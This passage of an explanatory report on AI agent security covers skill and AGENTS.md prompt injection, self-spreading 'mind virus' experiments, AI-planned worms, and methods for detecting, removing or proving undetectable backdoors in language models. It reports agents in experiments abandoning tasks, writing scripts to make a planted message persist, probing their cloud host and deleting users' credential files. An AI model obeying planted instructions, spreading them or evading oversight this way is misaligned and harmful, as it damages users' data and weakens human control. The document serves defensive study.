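Sonnet 4.6's judgement was nearly the same in Claude Code as with minimal tools. Among tasks in which it either carried out the attack or refused, it carried out the attack in 37% in Claude Code (33 of 89) and 36% with minimal tools (17 of 47). The attack succeeded about twice as often overall in Claude Code because the full harness made Sonnet better at using skills, so it reached the harmful step more often. A low success rate can therefore mean that an agent isn't capable enough to reach that step. The same comparison isn't possible for Haiku, because 56 of its runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

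Haiku's 72 failures in Claude Code also contrast with the 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 in *Skill-Inject*, likely because the harmful steps were disguised as normal setup work. Zhuang and colleagues found that agents were fairly good at recognising suspicious hidden text but often carried out harmful steps that looked routine, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. A model that refuses to encrypt the user's files may still add an unknown server to the settings.

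The team also gave Sonnet the instruction and memory files of an imaginary solo developer. Refusals fell from 56 to 52, which the team presents as evidence that a user's own files can change an agent's security. But successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

*AgentTrap* doesn't estimate how often users would suffer each kind of harm, because it balances its tasks across 16 kinds instead of copying the mix found in marketplaces. It also used GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models it tested, to judge the less clear-cut outcomes.

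### Planted instruction files

Coding agents also follow instruction files in the folder where they start. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026 by Forever Security, which sells monitoring for agents, describes an attack through such a file on a customer's computer. A coding agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious, and the company's software blocked the installation before any code ran. The instruction came from a file in the customer's Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and was named AGENTS.md, a common name for instruction files.

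This was a real attempted attack, but nobody knows how the file reached the computer. Forever Security showed in its own tests that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, though this doesn't prove that the customer's file arrived that way. The company also ran the attacker's original file in an isolated machine, where OpenAI's Codex followed its instructions and ran the malicious package. VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of the company's tests. According to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, Claude Code did so in about half.

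The danger depends on people starting agents in the Downloads folder, and about half of the company's customers do. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) cautions that the company's report is partly advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The blocked installation is stronger evidence than the percentages, because the package was already publicly listed as malware.

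Attackers have reportedly planted instruction files in code repositories too. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) relays a finding by JFrog in late October of 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files, though the count doesn't show whether any agent opened one of the repositories. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, showed that a repository that looks clean can lead Claude Code to give an attacker remote access.

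### How a hijack lasts beyond one session

OpenClaw adds a file called SOUL.md to the system prompt every time the agent starts. The file describes the agent's character and standing goals, and the agent can edit it. If an attacker gets the agent to add a sentence there, that sentence becomes part of its instructions in every later session.

In February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described devinism, a skill presented as a harmless AI religion. Its installer writes reminders into SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, so deleting the skill's folder may leave them in place. Someone could use the same method to make an agent run commands without asking permission.

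In the experiments on spread described below, planted text spread more often from SOUL.md than from an ordinary file. The 88% of infected agents that stored the text in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for the 12% that stored it in an ordinary file. In 68% of attempts, the agents that used an ordinary file never passed the text on, usually because they did not notice it after waking up or did not act on it. These figures measure only spread, and a hijack can do harm without spreading, as a false bank account in the accounting firm's notes would.

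### When an infection grows

Whether an infection spreads widely depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infected agent causes. It equals the number of agents that an infected agent contacts times the chance of infecting each one. With 10 contacts and a 5% chance, the reproduction number is 0.5. A hundred infected agents would infect about 50 more, those would infect about 25, and the outbreak would die out after roughly 200 infections in all. With 10 contacts and a 20% chance, it is 2. One infected agent would infect two others, those would infect four, and the tenth round would add 1,024 infections.

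An outbreak grows only while the reproduction number, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, is above 1. A small change in the infection rate can therefore determine whether an outbreak ends quickly or becomes large. Growth slows as infected agents increasingly meet others that are already infected or immune. If the reproduction number starts at 2, protecting more than half of the agents stops the outbreak from growing.

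Researchers first built self-copying prompts for AI agents in 2024. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi created Morris II, named after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988, and tested it on AI email assistants. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's Prompt Infection passed malicious instructions between agents that worked together. Both showed that a prompt could copy itself, but the software around the models did much of the copying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that such attacks relied on a shared memory that stored incoming text word for word and later gave it to other agents, so the attacker did not have to persuade an agent to pass anything on.

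### The mind virus experiments

The August 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, from the Swiss university EPFL, Anthropic and Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether persuasion alone can spread a "mind virus" between agents. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To make one, they had Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, write and revise candidates over several generations, and kept those that spread best. They used Kimi because Claude models refused to help.

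In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One had a virus in its system prompt and could only send messages. The other five had coding tasks, access to files and a command line. Each virus promoted AI welfare, whale welfare, the dominance of one country or the supremacy of AI over humans. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end of the experiment.

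Benign ideas generally spread better than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy infected DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run with the whale virus, a team of Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale calls. In a run with AI supremacy, Gemini agents dropped their coding work, wrote scripts to keep their new message in place and probed the cloud service that hosted them. Agents probed the cloud service in only one of 20 trials, but tried to make the message persist much more often. Infected agents also often discussed converting or shutting out uninfected teammates.

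This experiment provides little evidence about sustained spread, because the original agent did much of the infecting itself. When the researchers allowed it to contact only one teammate, who would have to infect the rest, the virus usually spread no further.

The team's other experiment was a better test of sustained spread. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns to send messages and edit its own files. The harness then erased the conversation, so the virus could survive only in files. If the second agent had become infected, it then met a new clean agent. The researchers ran several meetings at each step and followed some viruses for ten steps.

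Ideas tended to change as they passed between agents. For example, a message about American dominance turned into a bland remark about the computer systems the agents ran on, but agents kept passing it on. Viruses that got agents to copy the text word for word kept their meaning better. No harmful ideology spread among Haiku agents in this experiment either.

Haiku was easier to infect when the virus contained a request for an action and a plausible reason for it. The team tested four actions: creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly marking a programmer's files, deleting files from the user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four viruses spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, and infection rates stayed fairly steady after a small early drop. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent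 Prompt Files* (2026) describes Haiku agents deleting a folder that contained login keys and a code project because the virus's text described the files as a previous user's leftovers. Some agents inspected the installation script before running it. A virus meant to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku, despite several attempts to develop one, but had some success on Gemini.

The infection rates were high enough for an outbreak in the test conditions. Combining the figures for agents that stored the text in SOUL.md and in other files gives an average chance of about 50% per meeting, so infections would grow if each infected agent met slightly more than two clean agents. But these were private conversations between agents that mostly had nothing else to do. Agents with coding tasks spread the viruses less, mainly because infected agents focused on their work and failed to pass the message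 on. Infection rates also fell substantially when the researchers presented the conversation as part of a social network, which made agents more suspicious. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were easier to infect.

Resistance also varied by model. Even when the virus was already in its own SOUL.md, Sonnet 4.6 refused it, deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as easy to infect with the action viruses as Haiku was. As in *Skill-Inject*, general ability was a poor predictor of resistance.

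### The one-paragraph warning

The simplest and most effective protection was a paragraph added to SOUL.md that warned about self-spreading ideas. It reduced infections to almost zero, and some warned agents even persuaded the infected agent to remove the virus from its files. The researchers then tried to develop viruses that could overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 candidates on Haiku 4.5 over 15 generations, and none spread beyond a single step, according to The Hacker News.

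A warning could make an outbreak shrink without reaching every agent. If each infected agent contacts 10 others and infects 50% of them, the reproduction number is 5. Completely protecting more than 80% of agents would bring it below 1, though the unprotected ones could still be infected.

The one-paragraph warning worked better here than the security policy in *Skill-Inject*, which stopped less than half of the attacks. The most likely explanation is that a mind virus has to include a request to pass it on, which ordinary work messages seldom contain. An agent that has been told to look for such requests can easily recognise them. A malicious instruction in a skill is harder to recognise because it can resemble the legitimate ones around it, and the agent has been told to follow the skill. If this explanation is right, the warning would do little against a harmful instruction that isn't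 designed to spread.

The warning may also not work against cleverer viruses. The search for viruses that could beat it used only one model, and the researchers describe their method as good enough for the experiment but not optimised. They did not try established techniques for getting past models' safeguards. The result shows only that the warning works against the viruses this method can produce.

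### Attempts to spread outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation in which a virus had to spread through public posts. Their usual method did not produce a working virus. Agents there were more likely to treat messages as suspicious, unrelated posts distracted them, and each repost diluted the message. Only a hybrid virus, which used an ordinary malicious script for part of the copying, had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. In archived posts from the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence of a very successful one.

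Marketplaces have carried skills written to spread. VirusTotal describes one called wake-up, which invites agents to join a "collective consciousness" and tells them to recruit others. The skill counts each member's recruits and has agents check an outside server for new instructions every four hours. VirusTotal thinks the skill may be an art project or a social experiment, but its operator could still send harmful instructions later, and an agent in a company might recommend the skill to employees or other agents. VirusTotal gives no figure for how many agents joined, so its account doesn't show whether the skill spread.

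No one appears to have documented a self-sustaining infection that spread from agent to agent outside a laboratory. Malware has spread between npm packages through stolen publishing tokens, but it did not depend on persuading an agent. The lack of known outbreaks is only partly reassuring, because an infection that stayed inside one company's agents might never appear in a public archive like Moltbook's.

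Attackers also currently have little reason to use a mind virus. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that agents on the same project often share a machine, so compromising one already gives access to everything. On a social network, posting the same message many times is simpler than spreading a virus. A virus would be more useful in, for instance, a company where only one agent can make payments and outsiders can reach it only through other agents. It would then also be hard to remove, because any agent left infected could reinfect the others after they were cleaned.

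The experiments differ from such a company in ways that could make spread either easier or harder. Most of the test agents started with almost no history and met other agents that had no reason to ignore them. Real agents have long records, varied tasks and often a system prompt that they can't edit. But they also run for months, and they may have access to mail and other services that could carry a message.

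### Worms that use a model to attack

In the cases so far, the attacker turns somebody else's agent against its user. A worm can also bring its own model, which plans the attack. The computers it infects don't need to have an AI agent, so a warning in an agent's system prompt would not protect them.

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a worm of this kind that they had built for research. An ordinary worm such as WannaCry exploits weaknesses its makers chose in advance, and owners can stop it by fixing those weaknesses. The research worm instead works out a separate plan for each machine. It runs open-weight models on computers it has already taken over, so it doesn't depend on an AI company that could cut it off. In the test, it spread across a network of Linux and Windows machines and smart devices. According to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*,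 the network was in an isolated laboratory with no internet connection.

Once most owners have fixed the weakness that an ordinary worm uses, its chance of infecting each new machine falls close to zero, and its reproduction number falls too. A worm that can plan may keep both higher by looking for other weaknesses, although it still needs to find one. Tests on a laboratory network can show that this method works, but not how many machines such a worm would infect on the internet, where defenders would be trying to stop it.

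Anthropic issued a related warning on 12 October. CBS News' *“AI worms” may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports that the company's researchers think small models may be "months away" from being able to copy themselves between devices such as televisions and ovens. No one could switch off such a worm from a single place. This is a forecast, not a report of a worm already in circulation.

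Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert named Watkins, who is less worried. The largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data through a company's network would attract attention. Watkins expects criminals to use agents to speed up their existing methods instead. This objection is strong for the largest models but much weaker for the small ones in Anthropic's warning. A model with 4 billion parameters can fit in about 2 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Guan and colleagues' worm also doesn't need to run a model on every device it infects, since it can use some only to reach further targets.

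GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that AI companies have good reason to test whether their models can enable such worms. The experts consulted for the report disagreed about which rules for releasing models would reduce the danger most. The report describes all its estimates as highly uncertain because they rest on few experts and patchy evidence.

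## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, so someone who downloads a model has to look for a backdoor in other ways. Researchers have looked for signs of backdoors in what models memorise, their internal activity and their weights. Several of these methods work well on backdoors that researchers planted to test them, but it is unknown how well they would work on a real attacker's backdoor.

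### Why guessing the trigger fails

Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that even a small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and that a trigger can be several tokens long. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than 3,700 years. The tester would also have to recognise the misbehaviour when it appeared, and an error such as a wrong bank account on an invoice can be hard to spot.

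Some more sophisticated methods adjust a candidate phrase step by step to make the model's output more suspicious. Khilar cites a public competition in which this approach was about as good at recovering known triggers as picking random sentences. A trigger can also be a writing style, a sentence structure or a situation, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify situational triggers when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

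### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Microsoft published a method that avoids most of this search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat some of its training data. Language models memorise part of this data, and the team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its words. On average, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour.

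Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar texts and keeps the recurring strings from the largest group.

It then cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three effects. The first is on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the model's processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt gives them little attention, as if the model handled the trigger separately. This pattern appears as two triangles on a chart of attention. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner combines the three measurements in a weighted sum and keeps the ten best-scoring candidates.

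Finally, the scanner runs the model with and without each of the ten candidates. If a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner can work without finding the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time. Models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 often responded to any three of the five tokens, though those based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to fragments.

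### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, of which it had made 45 and downloaded two. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the backdoored models responded to the trigger with one fixed hostile sentence, and six wrote insecure code.

| Hidden behaviour | Base model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
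| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models (7 and 13 billion) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

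The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. It beat two earlier scanners, one of which had to be given the hidden behaviour. In the five models it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten.

These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, not the share of all backdoors it would find. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner with a true rate of about 20% would still have a reasonable chance of producing none.

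The scanner can search for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but its result depends on someone having chosen a suitable check. In the insecure-code test, comparing answers for similarity would not have worked, because insecure code varies from one answer to the next. The team instead used a program that looks for security flaws, and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. This limit matters more for agents, since a backdoor that copies client files or changes a payment would need a different check.

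Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect and recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers, and they note that an attacker might train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

They also assumed that the attacker adds the backdoor by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues poisoned their models during pretraining and then trained them on clean data, so these models might repeat the clean examples instead of the poisoned ones. No one has published a test of the scanner on such a model.

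### Triggers defined by meaning

The scanner needs the model to leak its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this premise on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their backdoors respond to meaning rather than a fixed string. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaves when a user expresses obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, in whatever words. There may be less to memorise verbatim when every poisoned example words the trigger differently. A test on one model doesn't prove that triggers based on meaning never leak, but it is a good reason not to rely on leaks alone.

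The team proposes a detector that doesn't need them. It trains a second model, presumed clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers a model computes internally while processing text) on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The detector then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ. Those close to the trigger in meaning should rank near the top, where a human auditor can look for a common theme.

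Haselhorst and colleagues tested this method on eight backdoored models, using 518 groups of ten prompts. On a scale where 1 means the relevant groups are in the best possible order, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, while random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. For the Harry Potter model, a group of prompts that only mentioned the books scored about six standard deviations above the average.

The researchers made the test somewhat easier by deliberately placing a few groups near the triggers. The method also has the opposite weakness to Microsoft's, because an auditor is unlikely to find an arbitrary string they don't already have when no other text is close to it in meaning. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The team warns that a clean result does not prove a model has no backdoor.

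Another approach is to monitor the model's activations while it works and raise an alarm when it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors of this kind scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well they separate imminent misbehaviour from normal operation. These results come from controlled experiments, and the paper cautions that the detectors may fail on a different model family or if an attacker has trained the model to evade them. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

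### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It requires a trustworthy copy of the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. The method subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed. It then calculates how strongly those changes alter the model's processing of each token in the vocabulary. If the fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, that word should score high.

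On its own this ranking is almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to boost the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions had scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same scores for several clean fine-tuned versions and converts the suspect's score for each token into a standard score:

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of the clean scores

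The method returns the token with the highest z. An auditor who knows one word of a trigger can try likely completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes.

Khilar committed to a written procedure, then tested it on triggers devised afterwards. It identified part of the true trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The models had only six different triggers, because Khilar trained several copies with each, but picking the right token out of about 50,000 every time can't be luck. The method fails against an attacker who knows how it works and trains the model to evade it, and this training doesn't necessarily weaken the backdoor.

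The detector is unproven on current models for other reasons too. Khilar tested it only on models with up to 0.5 billion parameters and on one artificial task, in which an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger. Another detector that reads weights got a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing scores 0.5). Khilar calls the effect of model size the most important open question.

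The method's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to guess what the backdoor does. Not having to run the suspect model matters less, because a model without tools can only produce text. The method would suit the accounting firm if it had downloaded a stranger's improved version of a well-known model. It would not help if the original model had been poisoned during pretraining, because both versions would then contain the backdoor.

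### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Instead of searching for backdoors, a defender could assume that every downloaded model has one and try to remove it. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, so researchers have developed more specialised methods.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons (small computing units within the network) most closely tied to backdoor activity and disabled them. They first searched for token sequences that act like the trigger, which is easier than finding the exact trigger because several variants usually work. Disabling 0.1% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms across six open models. On average, the treated models kept 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding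 and following instructions.

A 95% relative reduction would bring an attack that worked 60% of the time down to 3%. That may not be low enough for an agent that encounters the trigger often. If each encounter had an independent 3% chance of setting off the backdoor, the attack would have a 46% chance of working at least once in 20 encounters. The loss of ability is modest for a model known to be backdoored, but a firm that treated every download would mostly be weakening clean models.

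Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, weakened unknown backdoors by adding a known one and then removing it. They observed that different triggers with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, particularly in the middle and later layers. They therefore taught the model a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained it to behave well when that trigger appeared, which also weakened the unknown backdoor. They report a large drop in attack success with little loss of usefulness, and better results than existing defences, which often failed to suppress the backdoor or made the model less useful.

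Both teams mainly studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's purpose, and Li and colleagues' search also starts from harmful requests. The attacker's purpose is harder to guess when the model is an agent, because the backdoor might make it leak files, delete them or redirect a payment. Many of these actions are legitimate in other circumstances, so the defender can't simply train the model never to take them.

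Researchers can also easily mistake a sign of the backdoor for its cause. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

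The accounting firm also wouldn't be able to tell whether a treatment had worked. The researchers could measure the drop in attack success only because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers.

### Proofs that some backdoors can't be found

Better scanners may never solve the whole problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker who controls training can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows it how to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

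One version of the proof uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature and, if so, changes the model's answer. A tester who can only submit inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find even one case where the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover testers who can inspect the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

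In the other version, the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, hiding a pattern in them that can't be detected without a key. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with access to the weights and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They proved this for two simple kinds of classifier, not for language models. Khilar lists later proofs for larger networks, including image-recognition models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

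All these attackers build the weights themselves or control the randomness of training. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoned data would leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about attackers who can only poison the data. Every backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If the attacker can supply only labelled examples, the training procedure must learn the rule from them. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule just as accurately. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoned data to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

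Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on the number in a single position, the backdoored models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way based on a cryptographic problem, both sets of models did no better than chance. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

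This theorem is reassuring about cryptography but not about scanning, because it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. The figures above come from runs with 10,000 examples, and a firm that had seen 10,000 of its invoices go wrong would already know it had a problem. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, and that detecting a backdoor and obtaining the examples are separate problems. In one experiment, an existing search method generated good enough examples when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but the search was given the backdoor's fixed output.

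The protection the theorem offers depends on the attacker's position. The theorem roughly fits an attacker who posts poisoned web pages or supplies fine-tuning data. It does not restrict one who publishes altered weights, since a publisher can edit the weights directly. The experiments on altered weights by Syros and colleagues and by Zhang and Pei used poisoned examples, so Kaneko's argument would apply to those backdoors, but a more sophisticated publisher would not need to rely on poisoned examples.

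Goldwasser and colleagues also considered protections that don't depend on detection. A developer could supply a mathematical proof that it had trained the model as agreed, with honestly chosen random numbers. Producing the proof would take far more computing than the training alone, and the method works only when the customer can specify the whole training procedure. Brief further training by the customer would not be enough, because the signature-based backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described can survive it.

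### What a clean scan justifies

A positive result can be strong evidence of a backdoor. If a scanner reports a phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave, anyone with the weights can test the phrase, and a false alarm should fail the test. A working phrase still doesn't prove malice, since some developers insert harmless triggers to identify their models.

A clean result is much weaker evidence, and its value depends on which backdoors the scanner can detect. Suppose the accounting firm thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor. If every possible backdoor resembled the 41 in Microsoft's main test, a clean scan would reduce that chance to about 0.12%. If only half did and the scanner missed the rest, the chance would fall only to about 0.56%. The 1% and the half are invented for illustration, and no one has the data to replace them with real figures.

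A clean scan from Microsoft's tool therefore means the model probably lacks a short, fixed trigger, added by fine-tuning, that produces a fixed response. It provides little evidence about triggers based on meaning, poisoning during pretraining, or actions for which nobody has written a check. A second scanner of a different kind would cover some of these gaps. But none of these tests involved an agent that takes harmful actions through its tools, so a clean scan is not a good reason for the firm to give its assistant more access to client files or payments.

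## Tests of defences for components and running agents

Since nobody can certify a downloaded model as clean, users need other protections. Before installing a component, they can check who published it, whether it has changed and whether a scanner flags it. Once the agent is running, they can limit what a bad component can do. Researchers tested skill scanners fairly thoroughly in 2026. For most of the other defences, the best evidence is how well they would have worked against known attacks.

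### Publisher identity and signatures

Marketplaces usually show which account published a component. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found an owner's name on 99.82% of the 65,175 ClawHub listings in a June 2026 snapshot. But anyone can open an account, and 77.86% of the listings had no stars or comments to help users judge the owner.

A digital signature is stronger evidence. The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The user's software calculates the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file came from someone who held the secret key, and nobody has altered it since it was signed. A provenance record adds a signed statement of which build system made the file and from which source code.

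A signature shows where a package came from, but it doesn't show that the package is safe. Nx's malicious packages had no provenance record, and Mastra's did not come from its usual build system, so an installer that required the correct provenance record would have refused both. But the malicious version of Amazon Q came out of AWS's release process and could have carried a valid signature. The developer of postmark-mcp could also have put a valid signature on every version, including the one that copied users' email. Xiong and Zhang likewise note that what signed provenance certifies is narrow and does not include safety.

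A signed model can still contain a backdoor introduced during training. If a repackager compresses the model, the developer's signature no longer matches the file, and the user has to trust the repackager's signature instead. Skills have even less protection. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe signing on ClawHub as a proposal that nobody had yet implemented.

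A registry can also make mistakes in how it identifies publishers. Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM adopted on PyPI after it was attacked, lets a registry accept releases from a project's own build system without a stored token. npm has a similar system. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm recognised a trusted code repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. A name can pass to a new owner, so a stranger could have gained the right to publish a project's releases without stealing a password.

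Bloom Security, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have taken over, with over 10 million downloads between them. This is Bloom's own count of exposed packages, not of actual takeovers. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. The general lesson is to tie trust to an identifier that nobody can reassign.

### Inventories of components

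A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with their suppliers and versions. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and for an agent it should also include skills and connectors. The owner can use the list to quickly check whether a newly discovered attack affects them, though it does not show whether a component is safe. Such a list would have been useful during the LiteLLM attack, when some people had the package only because another program had installed it.

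An agent's inventory goes out of date quickly. According to Adebayo, Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and almost 350 on some developers' machines, not counting those packages' dependencies. A typical machine runs three agents. A list compiled by hand once a year would miss most of these installations, so the software that installs the components has to keep the record.

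### Exact versions and waiting periods

Fixing a version means telling the installer to use one specific release that somebody has already checked. This protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image. But a version number is not enough, because attackers can relabel code, as they did with Trivy's GitHub component. Users also need to record the fingerprint of the code they approved.

In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The owner of a plugin's repository could replace an approved plugin with malicious code without the user clicking anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the approved version by its fingerprint but never checked that the code they received matched.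 Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so a plugin could have become malicious after months of harmless use.

The fix is to calculate the fingerprint of the code that arrives and refuse it if it doesn't match. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* points out that no marketplace can do this for the user, so users have to update the agent itself. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. AIR says the flaw affected millions of agents, but the only attacks Trent mentions are AIR's own demonstrations.

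Staying on a fixed version of a program also keeps out security updates. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes serious flaws that researchers found in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. The makers then addressed all of them, but anyone who had frozen an old version would have kept the flaws.

PyPI suggests waiting three days before installing a new release, which gives other people time to discover a problem but doesn't verify the release itself. When agents install packages on their own, a company can't rely on people remembering to wait. Trent recommends sending all installations through an internal server or a list of approved packages. Such a server could impose the delay on both people and agents.

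The table gives estimates of which of these checks would have stopped the attacks described earlier. The estimates are inferred from the incident reports, not from tests.

| Attack | Insisting on a signed build record | Fixing the version and fingerprint | Waiting three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | No | Yes | Unknown |
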